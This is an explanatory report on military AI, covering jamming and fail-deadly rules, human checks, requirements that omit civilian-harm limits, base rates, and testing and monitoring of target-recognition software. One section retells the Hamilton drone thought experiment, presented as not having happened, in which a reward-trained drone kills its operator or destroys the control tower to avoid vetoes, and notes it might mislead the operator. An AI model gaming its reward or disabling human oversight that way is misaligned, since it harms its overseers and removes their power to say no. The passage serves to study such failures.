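The formula also cannot replace the law of war. If the gain from hitting a target were 99 times the loss from a mistake, the threshold would fall to 0.01, and a system following the formula would fire at something that was almost certainly not a target. That might make sense for a ship's gun when the object is either an incoming missile or a decoy, but it would be very hard to reconcile with the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants if the object were either a fighter or a shepherd.

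### When the radio link fails

Enemies try to jam the radio links between drones and their operators. The designers therefore have to decide in advance what a drone should do when it loses contact, and Scharre describes three possible rules:

- **Fail-safe:** the drone attacks only targets that people have already approved, and may not use lethal force to defend itself.
- **Fail-dangerous:** the drone may also use limited lethal force in self-defense.
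- **Fail-deadly:** the drone may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

A stricter rule would make the drone break off every attack when the link fails, but a jammer would then protect any target within its range. Horowitz says some Ukrainian drones now have software that recognises permitted types of target, so they can finish an attack by themselves if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. He calls this ability an absolute necessity for militaries that face heavy jamming.

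A working link between a weapon and its crew can protect people on the ground, as a strike in the Kosovo war shows. On 17 April 1999, an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar, and a weapons officer on the jet steered it using video from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later confirmed that the building was a church and showed no identifiable radar. Calling off the strike served both mission completion and harm avoidance, because destroying a church would not have silenced a radar, but the crew needed the link to find that out. If jamming had cut the link in those last seconds, a weapon programmed to continue would probably have hit the church.

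The United States told the UN talks in August 2018 that even an attack on an authorised target could be unintended if circumstances changed after the commander approved it, for example because the two sides agreed a ceasefire. US policy therefore requires these weapons to complete an engagement within the time that commanders intend. If they can't, they must stop or request further instructions from an operator. A weapon that has lost its link to the operator can't request instructions, so it must stop when the time runs out.

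A time limit reduces the conflict but does not remove it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. A ceasefire is unlikely to begin in that time, but a child could still walk up to the target. If a weapon circles for hours in search of a target, there is much more time for circumstances to change and make the attack wrong. Scharre acknowledges that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes carry less overall risk for friendly forces, but a commander who chooses it for that reason may be shifting the risk to civilians.

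### Speed and checking

Some attacks come too fast for people to approve each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships, has had an automatic mode since 1980 for when more missiles arrive than a sailor can track. Horowitz notes that the Navy has used the system to protect ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Firing quickly mostly serves both the mission and harm avoidance here, because a slow response could get the crew killed and there are usually few civilians in the line of fire.

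Near an air base, a quick mistake could bring down a friendly plane. A related American system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells automatically blocks fire around friendly aircraft, and a person still confirms each target. Scharre considers this combination close to ideal because the machine tracks aircraft better than people can, and the person can react to things the designers did not foresee.

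However, a human check can take time and add little protection, as it did when the Patriot shot down the Tornado. The Patriot system misclassified the jet as a missile, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and a human operator authorised the engagement. Army investigators later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

How long it is worth waiting for a good check depends on H. Suppose a contact has a 0.8 probability of being a real target, and a check always gives the right answer but lets some real targets escape. If H equals B, firing at once is worth 0.6B (0.8B minus 0.2B). Checking first is worth 0.8B multiplied by the share of targets that stay in reach, so it is better only if fewer than a quarter escape. If H is 9B, firing at once has an expected loss of 1B, and checking is worthwhile even if nearly every target escapes. A commander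 who gives civilian harm little weight may therefore see a check as a delay that lets targets escape, while someone who counts that harm in full would insist on it.

In 2019, US officials gave a similar answer without the algebra. They said that whether a person may rely on a machine's assessment of a target depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other information supports the assessment, and how urgent the decision is. If the machine is often wrong, other information contradicts its assessment, and the decision is not urgent, the person should look for more information before striking.

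Speed can also harm both sides, even if each gains by being faster than the other. In May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices drop too quickly, but Scharre points out that no referee can call a time-out in a war. If two militaries automate their responses to keep up with each other, fighting could escalate before either government decides that it should, even if each commander's system performs exactly as required. 80,000 Hours discussed this danger with him under the name "flash war".

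### Harmful orders

The agreement argument assumes that the commander wants to avoid harming civilians. Suppose a commander orders drones to destroy every truck on a certain road at night, knowing that refugees use it. The software recognises trucks with 99 percent accuracy, so the engagement threshold does not protect the refugees. The commander's order defines what counts as a target in the formula, and that definition includes the refugees' truck, so more accurate software would only carry out the order more completely.

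Schneider asked Horowitz how much the rules could matter if a secretary of war told commanders to kill everybody on a boat and no inspector general remained to object. Horowitz answered that this would be a question of whether the Pentagon follows the law and "not an AI issue". He said it might be a reason to refuse to work with the Pentagon at all, but that it has no particular bearing on autonomous weapons.

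He is right that an unlawful order is unlawful whether soldiers carry it out with rifles or drones. But automation may change how many people are in a position to object. Scharre notes that people can ignore orders that make no sense, such as a radio message to attack friendly forces or coordinates that turn out to be their own base, while an autonomous system lacks that flexibility. In his examples, refusal serves the mission. The same capacity lets a soldier refuse to fire on refugees, although soldiers don't always do so, and Scharre also acknowledges that people commit deliberate atrocities. An order that needs fifty soldiers gives fifty people a chance to object, and one that needs a single drone operator gives far fewer. (Some AI companies build models that refuse certain requests, which raises the separate question of who should decide what they refuse.)

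### The drone that attacked its operator

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces a summary of remarks that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, made at a London conference in May 2023. In his account, a simulated drone had the task of destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final approval for each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. Its trainers then took away points for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to control it.

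None of this happened, even in a simulation. Hamilton later said he misspoke and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had not conducted any such simulations (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*). Hamilton maintained that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

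The story illustrates a real problem in training software with rewards. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator approves 6 of 10 strikes. Obeying earns 60 points. If the drone can fire freely once the operator is dead, killing the operator earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that total to 50, so obeying earns more. But destroying the tower still earns 100. Each new penalty discourages one way of getting around the operator but not the others. A better rule would award points only for strikes the operator approves, since a drone without an operator could then earn no points. Even that rule might reward a drone for misleading the operator about what it has found.

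The story can't show how likely such behaviour is in a real weapon, because no weapon behaved that way. It also leaves out ordinary safeguards. The War Zone asked why a drone that supposedly needed human approval could fire without it, and why its designers had not blocked attacks on friendly forces.

No commander wants a drone that kills its operator, so the drone failed at both mission completion and harm avoidance, even as it collected points. Its score counted destroyed missile sites but left out the operator's right to say no, which was part of what the commander wanted.

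## How do requirements documents turn the two goals into numbers?

The list of numbers in a real weapons program's requirement is similar to the score in Hamilton's drone story. Engineers mostly build and test to that list, so it matters whether it includes only military trucks found or also ambulances marked by mistake.

### From a need to a number

A requirement starts with a gap between what a force needs to do and what it can do. Suppose that analysts can't watch all the video from their drones and keep missing military trucks. Their service describes the gap, proposes software to fill it, and states how well the software must perform. Each important property usually gets two values, a minimum and a desired level. For the truck software, the minimum might be marking 90 percent of military trucks and the desired level 95 percent. (Officials call these the "threshold" and the "objective".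 This threshold is unrelated to the engagement threshold for firing.)

AcqNotes' *Key Performance Parameter*, a reference page on defense buying, describes the desired value as a level that brings "a significant increase in operational utility". By this definition, making a system less dangerous to bystanders might be a reason to ask for better performance, but only if someone considers that useful in operations.

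The most important properties become key performance parameters, and the next most important become key system attributes. According to the National Academies, the program's test plan contains their minimum and desired values, and both developmental and operational testers check the parameters and attributes.

Until 2025, the services developed requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' vice chiefs and chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, approved the parameters. The council also had to approve any change to a minimum.

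### The 2025 reform

Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS in a memo of 20 August 2025. This let the services set requirements again after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

*Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a version of the order issued by the Office of the Secretary of War and dated 7 November, directs the council to stop, as far as the law permits, approving the services' own requirements. (The Department of Defense has used Department of War as a secondary name since September 2025.) The council instead ranks the most serious operational problems the services share. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board selects some of those problems for analysis and recommends funding. The vice chairman and the deputy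 secretary jointly lead the board, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025).

The replacement took effect on 15 January 2026. The briefing slides *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)* (2026) summarise the new system, in which each service approves its own requirements and writes them in its own format. The council can still review a program, but the slides list only three subjects for review: whether the system works with other systems, duplicates them, and helps with the ranked problems. Certifications that the joint process used to require are now up to the services.

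So in most cases, the service that wants the truck software now also decides what counts as good enough. Under the old council, an Army program had to persuade the Navy and the Air Force before it lowered a minimum, though the council was not independent, since its members were senior officers of the same services.

### Which harms had a standard place

The 2018 JCIDS manual required four key performance parameters, according to AcqNotes: survivability, force protection, energy and sustainment. The first two concern harm and had already been mandatory for years; the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCIDS Manual* (2007) lists them among that edition's changes.

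Force protection, unlike survivability, concerns people. AcqNotes' *Force Protection Key Performance Parameter* describes it as preventing or mitigating hostile actions against "friendly personnel, military and civilian". That could cover a civilian mechanic travelling in an armoured vehicle, but it would not cover a villager whom the vehicle's gun hits by mistake, because the villager is not friendly personnel and the shot is not a hostile action.

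The military does put casualties into numbers when its own people are at risk. *Force Protection and Personnel Casualties Guidance 3.0*, from the operational test office (DOT&E), tells testers to evaluate how vulnerable a crewed system's occupants are to likely threats. It suggests "expected casualties" as a measure, with details of the type and severity of injuries. Testers must address force protection even if the vehicle can't survive the attack.

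None of the four mandatory parameters did the same for civilians near a target. One reason may be that such harm is harder to tie to a piece of equipment. Engineers can set off a mine under a vehicle and estimate the injuries inside, but how many civilians a missile kills depends heavily on where commanders fire it. That is a good argument against setting one number for every weapon. It applies less to a limit on how often software mistakes a bus for a tank, since testers can measure that before a war.

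A program could add its own limits, and some public rules do restrict harm to civilians. One was the 1 percent limit on cluster munition duds, which the department later reversed. The amended system safety standard now mentions civilian harm. Before the Army issues equipment to its troops, it also asks whether the program has identified hazards to soldiers, civilians and equipment and either mitigated or accepted them, according to *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Schumeg and Werner, 2023), slides from the Army's Armaments Center. Programs must answer this question, but it doesn't set a maximum level of harm.

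Accuracy requirements probably do the most to limit harm in numbers, although they exist mainly for the mission. Engineers often state a weapon's accuracy as its circular error probable, C, the radius around the aim point within which half the shots land. If misses follow a bell curve of equal width in each direction, the share of shots that land farther away than a distance R is

2^(−(R/C)²)

With a C of 10 metres, about 6 percent of shots land more than 20 metres from the aim point. With a C of 5 metres, only about 1 in 65,000 do. Halving C therefore makes a miss of that size about 4,000 times rarer, which makes people who live next door to a target much safer. These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve. Errors from faults such as a broken fin do not, so real weapons do worse. But C measures only distance from the aim point, so a weapon can meet its requirement and still hit the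 wrong house. For AI that helps to choose targets, the more relevant number is how often it picks the wrong object.

### A Navy requirement, line by line

Formal requirements for AI weapons are rarely public, but the military publishes some research solicitations, which tell companies what to build. Navy SBIR's *Robust Maritime Target Recognition* (2023) comes from a program that funds research by small businesses. The Navy wanted software for aircraft that could tell combatant ships from non-combatant ones in ordinary and infrared images. At shorter range, the software should also identify the ship. These are its main measures:

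| Measure | Minimum | Desired | Ships covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classification | Above 90% | Above 95% | Combatants |
| Correct identification | Above 95% | Above 98% | Combatants |
| Estimated distance to the ship | Within 3% | Not stated | Ships correctly classified |
| Estimated angle from the ship's bow | Within 2 degrees | Not stated | Ships correctly classified |
| Non-combatants wrongly called combatants | Not stated | Not stated | None |

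The percentages in the first line cover only combatants, so they don't measure how well the software separates warships from fishing boats and ferries. Software that called every ship a combatant would pass the first line. It would fail the second, because it would also have to identify each warship. But software that identified warships accurately would pass the second line even if it mistook some ferries for warships.

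The third and fourth lines concern the ship's position and heading. They apply only after a correct classification, so they don't limit misclassification either. The solicitation also estimates that the software will need three-dimensional templates of 1,000 to 2,000 vessels, and it asks companies to test an early prototype on "a representative set of combatant vessels". A company could do that without testing the prototype on ferries or any other civilian ships. In the next phase, the Navy would supply data for a fuller evaluation, and that data might include civilian ships.

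One bidder asked what rates of false positives and false negatives would be acceptable. The Navy gave no number, answering that telling similar warships apart, such as frigates and destroyers, was critical and that companies should seek the best performance possible. It did mention two protections: the software may decline to classify a ship if the image is too poor, and a human operator will generally make the final decision. Another bidder asked whether 70 or 80 percent accuracy would count as failure, and the Navy replied that its thresholds were reasonable "for combatants".

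This was early research, and a program that later bought the software could add a limit on errors with civilian ships. The Navy also warned companies that such systems can behave unexpectedly when conditions differ even slightly from those in training. Still, the numbers a company sees first will influence what it builds, and here all the recognition percentages are for warships.

Some solicitations state no error limit. Navy SBIR's *Maritime Target Automatic Target Recognition from Inverse Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2018), for the program office that buys Tomahawk missiles, lists poor false-alarm performance among the reasons few radar systems for recognising targets are widely used in weapons. It mentions the need to avoid "collateral damage to non-targets" but sets no limit itself, although it refers to government performance objectives that may contain one. *Platform-Agnostic, Open Architecture,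 Advanced Automated Search & Track and Target Recognition Enhancement*, a special operations topic from June 2026 for aircraft such as the AC-130J gunship, seeks a lighter workload for crews and a faster "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. HigherGov's copy of the topic contains no error limit.

Some topics do restrict false alarms, usually to help the people who use the system. In a mine-hunting topic, HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning*, the Navy wanted software that could learn from a tenth of the usual training data without raising the probability of false alarms. In Navy SBIR's *Active Detection of Low-Observable Surface Targets through Electro-Optical Means*, a 2026 topic on spotting sea drones and periscopes, the Navy puts detection ahead of a low false-alarm rate because cameras and an operator will check each contact. It wants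 to reduce false alarms only to a number one operator can manage. That limit is sensible for a sensor that only points a camera, but it is based on the operator's workload and doesn't account for what happens to a boat the operator misjudges.

These few solicitation topics show that the Navy can ask for software to separate combatants from non-combatants without stating how many non-combatants it may misclassify. We can't tell from them how often the military sets limits on harm in its requirements, because the formal documents may contain limits that the solicitations lack.

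### Why 95 percent can mean 28 percent

Adding a second percentage for non-targets would help but might not be enough. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95 percent of targets and 95 percent of non-targets. Testers try it on a range where half the objects are targets. A unit then uses it on patrol, where 20 in 1,000 objects are targets.

| | Test range | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 500 | 20 |
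| Other objects | 500 | 980 |
| Correct alarms | 475 | 19 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 28% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The classifier is exactly as good on patrol as it was on the range. But there are now 49 times as many other objects as targets, so even a small error rate on those objects produces more false alarms than there are targets to find. Statisticians call the share of targets among all objects the base rate. If t is the base rate, s the share of targets that the software marks, and f the share of other objects that it marks, then

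share of alarms that are correct = s × t / (s × t + f × (1 − t))

With s at 0.95, f at 0.05 and t at 0.02, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or 28 percent. To raise that share to 90 percent on the same patrol without missing more targets, f would have to fall to about 0.002, or roughly one false alarm for every 460 objects that aren't targets.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. Software that never raised an alarm on patrol would score higher, at 98 percent, because it would be right about 980 of every 1,000 objects.

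Some Army engineers are working on measures that would reveal this. Schumeg and Werner describe research on a "safety score" that gives separate weights to correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, with the weights depending on the application. They also list "target balance", the proportion of each class of object in a dataset, as a measure of data quality. Suppose a correct alarm adds one point, a false alarm subtracts one, and nothing else counts. The classifier would score 450 on the test range and minus 30 on patrol. As with the engagement threshold, someone first has to decide how much a false alarm matters.

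### A requirement that also limits harm

The original requirement might have been a single sentence: "The software shall classify at least 95 percent of objects correctly." Here is a version that covers both goals, again with invented numbers:

1. **Conditions.** The limits below apply to daylight video from a given camera at a given height, over roads where 2 to 10 percent of vehicles are military targets. The others include cars, buses, farm vehicles and ambulances.
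2. **Targets.** The software marks at least 70 percent of the targets. The desired value is 85 percent.
3. **Protected objects.** The software marks at most 1 in 1,000 of the other vehicles as targets. It also meets this limit separately for buses, farm vehicles and ambulances.
4. **Unclear images.** The software reports "unknown" when it can't classify a vehicle. Crews must not treat an unknown as a target, and an unknown target counts as a miss.
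5. **Stopping.** Crews stop using the marks to choose targets if conditions no longer match the first line, or if more than 15 of the last 100 alarms they checked were false. Somebody outside the program decides when they may resume.

On a patrol with 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles, software that just met these limits would give 14 correct alarms and about one false one, so about 93 percent of its alarms would be correct. The first line matters as much as the error limits, because a smaller share of the same software's alarms would be correct on a road with fewer military trucks.

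The third line sets separate limits because an average can hide a dangerous mistake. If 200 of 10,000 vehicles are targets, a limit of one error in 1,000 allows 9 false alarms. If 9 of the vehicles were ambulances, the software could mark all of them as targets and still stay within the overall limit, provided it made no other mistakes.

The stopping rule leaves some room for bad luck, because software that just met the other limits would produce six or seven false alarms in every 100 on that patrol, well below 15. The original classifier would produce about 72, so it would probably break the rule within its first 25 alarms. But the rule works only if crews have another way to check what the software marks. If they strike whatever it marks, they may never learn which alarms were false.

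Even this version can't protect a family standing beside a correctly marked truck, or refugees whose vehicles a commander has decided to count as targets.

### What the added limits cost

Pentagon officials would object that limits like these take time or money or reduce capability, and the numbers support the objection. The original classifier found 19 of the 20 targets on patrol, while the new requirement is to find only 14. Five more military trucks could get through, and some might carry the ammunition for an attack on friendly troops.

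The evidence also takes a lot of work to gather. To be 95 percent confident that the software marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulances, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 independent images of ambulances without an error. Buses and farm vehicles would each need the same number, for a total of 9,000, and the team might have to repeat the work after retraining the model.

In the 2025 order, Office of the Secretary of War officials argue that deterrence depends on fielding new technology faster, and they give every organisation a "simple test" of whether it is accelerating delivery. They forbid new review layers that might slow delivery. They also tell the services to look for ways to remove "low-value-add" reviews and certifications, and to give buyers more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost.

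Delay can lead to deaths. For urgent needs in an ongoing conflict, the new process aims for approval in 15 days and a first usable version within a year, to prevent mission failure or loss of life. *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)* states that the military accepts compromises in training and sustainability in exchange for this speed. Faster tools can also improve decisions. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* includes less fatigue for soldiers and "faster, more accurate decision-making" among the goals for target recognition on small drones. A tired soldier watching video without help may mistake more buses for military trucks than imperfect software would.

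The objection applies much more to some of the added lines than to others. Proving a very low error rate for each type of vehicle takes a lot of data, but writing down the expected mix of vehicles takes almost no effort and would have exposed the 28 percent problem before anyone bought the software. Commanders would have their own reason to want to know about that problem, because a crew that investigates 49 false alarms to find 19 trucks has less time to deal with the trucks.

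The freedom to trade performance also makes it more important to have a minimum standard for avoiding civilian harm. Suppose a team is six months late and can catch up by skipping its work on ambulances. If the requirement sets a minimum only for military trucks, the team can skip that work and still meet the requirement. If it also sets a minimum for ambulances, someone with authority over the requirement has to agree to lower that minimum before the team can skip the work.

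## What do military tests of AI measure, and what can they not show?

A limit on how often software may mark an ambulance as a target has little effect unless somebody tests whether the software meets it. Developmental testers check the software against its contract, and operational testers find out whether troops can accomplish a mission with it. To test software that marks military trucks in drone video, developmental testers might run 10,000 labelled images through it, count the hits and misses, and send the results to the company so it can fix the faults. Operational testers would give the software to a crew of analysts on a night shift, with dust in the air and a jammer nearby, and see whether the crew finds a convoy in time.

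The software might find every truck in the first test and still fail the second because it marks so many other things that the crew stops looking. Initial operational testing also comes before production decisions and supports them, according to a draft spending bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

In 2023, the National Academies committee found that the division between developmental and operational testing is blurred for AI. The Department of Defense has since published a guidebook for developmental testers and a manual for operational testers. Both extend testing past the point when troops start using a system.

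### What operational testers have to measure

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect in December 2024. Under it, testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems must determine whether a system is effective, suitable, survivable and, if it is a weapon, lethal. They base these judgments on evidence about the AI model, the whole machine, and the people who use it.

Test plans must include the model's accuracy, precision and recall. The manual also separates the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, adjust its settings with the second, and share the third with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. Testers withhold the fourth set from the developers. This set should resemble real operations and include examples unlike the training data, so a model that has only learned the quirks of its training images will do worse on it.

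Testers measure how often the whole system, including its users, does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how fast it responds. They also judge whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. The Patriot crew that approved the shot at the Tornado in 2003 would have done badly on that last measure. Testing the classification software alone could not have shown how readily a crew would trust it.

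The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The department planned to extend it to those methods when test procedures for them matured. As issued, it covers the software that marks trucks but not a drone trained with rewards, like the one in Hamilton's story, or a chatbot that drafts plans for a headquarters.

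### What the developmental guidebook adds

The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September 2025. Its methods are advice because it is not a directive. Its stated aim is "trusted mission capability" in complex environments. It covers systems that act physically, such as drones and robot boats, and excludes decision aids that do not. The truck-marking software therefore falls under the manual but not the guidebook when it only informs analysts, and the headquarters chatbot falls under neither.

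According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test, and software whose inner workings nobody can inspect may behave in unknown ways in untested situations. It also describes measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature", although operational testers have to judge this.

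It also points out that responsibility for safety shifts when a machine acts without human control. A driver who sees a child in the road can brake. If the vehicle drives itself, its designers, developers and testers must have anticipated that situation.

Several of the guidebook's recommended methods address harm more directly than an accuracy score does. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which grew out of Leveson's work on accidents, engineers start with the losses they want to prevent and ask which control actions could lead to them. For an armed drone, one such action might be continuing an attack after the operator has cancelled it. Other methods include failure path testing, adversarial testing, and runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors a system during operation and can intervene. The guidebook also recommends assurance cases, which set out a claim and the evidence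 for it.

### Where harm enters the verdict

Neither document sets a maximum rate of harm to civilians. The manual treats harm mostly as something to evaluate. The levels a model must reach are set in the requirement, which may omit buses.

| Subject | What the manual requires | Is there a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, suitability, survivability, lethality | Testers determine each one that applies | The requirement may set one |
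| Accuracy, precision, recall | Test plans include them | The requirement may set one |
| System safety | Testers evaluate it, and the result informs effectiveness and suitability | None in the manual |
| The department's five ethical principles for AI | The same | None in the manual |
| Consequences of possible errors | Testers evaluate them in the complete system | None in the manual |
| Civilians and the law of war | Neither is named | None in the manual |

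The Department of Defense manual's examples of safety problems are accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause "unnecessary harm to users, equipment, or other systems". The list does not mention bystanders, such as passengers on a bus. It is only illustrative, so a tester could add them, but a tester who left them out would still be following the manual. The manual's risk assessments similarly concern the user, the test, the program, the mission and the department's operations.

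There are two partial remedies. Test plans for autonomous weapons must also satisfy Directive 3000.09, which addresses unintended engagements. One of the five ethical principles is that AI should be "governable", meaning it can detect and avoid unintended consequences and people can switch it off if it misbehaves. A tester could count a strike on a bus as an unintended consequence. But the principle informs the verdict on a system and doesn't determine it, so a report could record poor results on buses and still find the system effective.

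In discussing contracts, the manual distinguishes the two goals. It says testers should seek access to documents on both "system safety assurance" and "mission performance assurance", although testers do not then give a separate verdict on safety.

### Why rare errors need so many trials

Testing for harm tends to take many more trials than testing for mission success, because the acceptable rate of harm is usually much lower and rarer events take more trials to rule out. Commanders can often accept a system that fails one mission in ten, but almost nobody would accept one that hits a bus that often.

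Let p be the chance that a system fails in one trial. The chance that it gets through one trial without failing is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To support a claim with 95 percent confidence, testers want a clean run so long that a system right at the limit would manage it only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

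Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a system should succeed at least 90 percent of the time, the largest acceptable failure rate, p, is 0.1. The formula gives −2.996 / −0.1054, or 28.4, so testers need 29 trials without a failure. If a harmful error should occur less than once in 10,000 uses, p is 0.0001 and testers need 29,956 trials without that error. When p is small, the number of trials needed, n, is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

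| Limit on failures | Clean trials needed | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

If a range can run 20 live trials a day, 29 trials take two days and 30,000 take more than four years.

A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 30,000 trials. Testers would then have to continue to about 47,400 trials in total without another error. A program manager with a deadline might reasonably consider that risk too high, even with a very safe system.

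The asymmetry comes from how rare the event is and not from harm as such. A claim that a missile works 9,999 times in 10,000 would need just as many trials, and a claim that a noisy engine damages fewer than one in ten mechanics' hearing would need only 29. (The one-in-a-billion limit for nuclear warheads was out of reach of testing for the same reason.)

Three further conditions make the real burden heavier than the table suggests.

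First, the trials have to be independent. If 100 flights produce 300 video frames each, the testers have 30,000 images but perhaps not much more than 100 independent trials, because frames from one flight show the same road in the same light. If the system made no errors in 100 independent trials, the testers could claim only that its error rate is below about 3 percent.

A trial is evidence that a system avoids harm only if the system could have caused harm during it. Live-fire ranges are usually kept clear of civilians for safety, so a drone's hits on 29 target trucks there are some evidence that it can complete missions but almost none that it would avoid hitting a civilian bus. Testers can add parked buses, dummies or actors at a safe distance, but the trial then measures how the system responds to stand-ins.

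Third, a system that passes can still cause some harm. If a force uses a system 50,000 times and its error rate is at the limit of 1 in 10,000, the force should expect about five harmful errors. Someone with authority over the requirement has to decide whether that is acceptable, and more testing can't replace that decision.

### Simulation, staged release and monitoring

Simulation is the obvious way to reach 30,000 trials, because a computer can run them overnight and include hazards such as children on the road without endangering anyone. The Department of Defense manual calls for using simulation to test rare and dangerous conditions, and for checking that the simulation accurately represents the system and its surroundings.

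The formula then supports a claim about missions in the simulator. How far that claim extends to real missions depends on what the simulator leaves out. Suppose one real mission in 1,000 passes over a crowded roadside market, the simulator contains no markets, and the software makes a harmful error in a tenth of those missions. Those errors alone would occur once in 10,000 missions and reach the limit, even though no simulated run contained a harmful error. The testers might fly 100 live missions to check the simulator, but there is a 90 percent chance that none would pass over a market.

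A staged release gathers evidence from real conditions while errors can still do little damage. Analysts could first use the truck software only to count vehicles, with no strike depending on it. If 20 crews each checked 50 of its marks a day, they would review 30,000 in a month. Commanders could then allow strikes that a second, independent source confirms, and drop that source only after it and the software have agreed for long enough. The early stages can't show everything, because crews who only count trucks have time to check each mark, while a crew in battle may not, and the enemy may not bother to deceive software that isn't yet guiding weapons.

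Monitoring continues after full release. Under the manual, test organisations must support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also make it possible to promptly detect data drift, where incoming images no longer resemble those the model learned from. Program managers must set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs further tests. These requirements are probably the most useful protection against errors that no test anticipated.

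Field monitoring records harm only when somebody learns of it. A crew can see that a missile missed but may never find out that the people in a destroyed car were a family, particularly if no friendly troops hold the area. If investigators discover one wrongful strike in ten, three known cases would imply about thirty in total. Failed missions are usually easier to count, so field data will tend to be more complete on mission failures than on harm.

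Monitoring also detects errors only after they happen. If an update raises the rate of harmful errors from 1 in 10,000 uses to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one error in the first 1,000 uses is only 63 percent. Crews could use the system for weeks before noticing a problem, and the first error they notice might kill someone.

### Conditions that change

The formula assumes that p stays the same from test to battlefield, which is often false for AI because a model's error rate depends on its inputs. Hypothetically, the truck software might make a harmful error once in 10,000 uses in clear air and once in 100 in a dust storm. If 1 percent of the test flights have dust, the overall rate is about 2 in 10,000. If the force then deploys somewhere with dust on 30 percent of flights, the rate rises to about 31 in 10,000, even though the software is unchanged and the test was done correctly.

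The Department of Defense manual notes that AI models often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. It therefore calls for testers to measure how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely the test data match conditions in the place of use. Both measures help only with differences that somebody has thought to record. For example, a dataset labelled by weather and time of day may not record whether local farmers paint their tractors green.

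### Enemies who choose the conditions

An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for weaknesses in the software. If a certain pattern of tape on a truck makes the software overlook it, the average detection rate across random trucks will barely reflect this, because hardly any of them carry the pattern. An enemy who discovers the pattern may put it on every truck, and a system that found 95 percent of trucks in tests could then find almost none.

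Operational testing of AI has to include deliberate attacks. The manual places them under live-fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality. Testers must try evasion (manipulating what the system sees) and data poisoning (corrupting the data used to train or test it). They must also query the system as an enemy might to learn how it works.

These attacks can cause harm as well as mission failure. An enemy can hide trucks from the software, so that the attacker misses some targets, or make buses look like trucks, so that the attacker kills the passengers, wastes missiles and perhaps loses public support. Because the requirement to test attacks falls under survivability and lethality, a test team could concentrate on attacks that hide real targets and neglect those that create false ones. Testing both would take little extra equipment, since the same people and tools can attempt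 either.

No number of failed attacks proves that a system can't be fooled. Testers can report that a team of a given size and skill tried for six weeks and found nothing. That is useful, but a rival state may have more people and may be able to try for years.

### Updates after the test

Applied strictly, the formula would require 30,000 new trials after every update, because a retrained model is a different model. According to the manual, training can produce different models even from the same data. The live trials would take four years, so a team that retrains each month couldn't repeat them after every update.

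The practical way to check a new version of a model is to rerun old tests automatically. A computer can test it on 30,000 stored images very quickly, and the manual's instructions are to automate as much as possible. Rerunning old tests reliably shows when a model has become worse at something it used to do well. It is less useful for assessing new abilities or performance in new conditions, so testers also need to add to the withheld dataset over time.

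Repeated use also weakens a test. A version right at the error limit has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If a team submits 20 such versions with independent results and fields whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Similar versions share many errors, so the real figure would be lower but still above 5 percent. Keeping the images secret doesn't solve this if the developers learn the score each time. Testers have to limit the number of attempts, require longer runs without errors, or replace the images.

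### The office that reviews the tests

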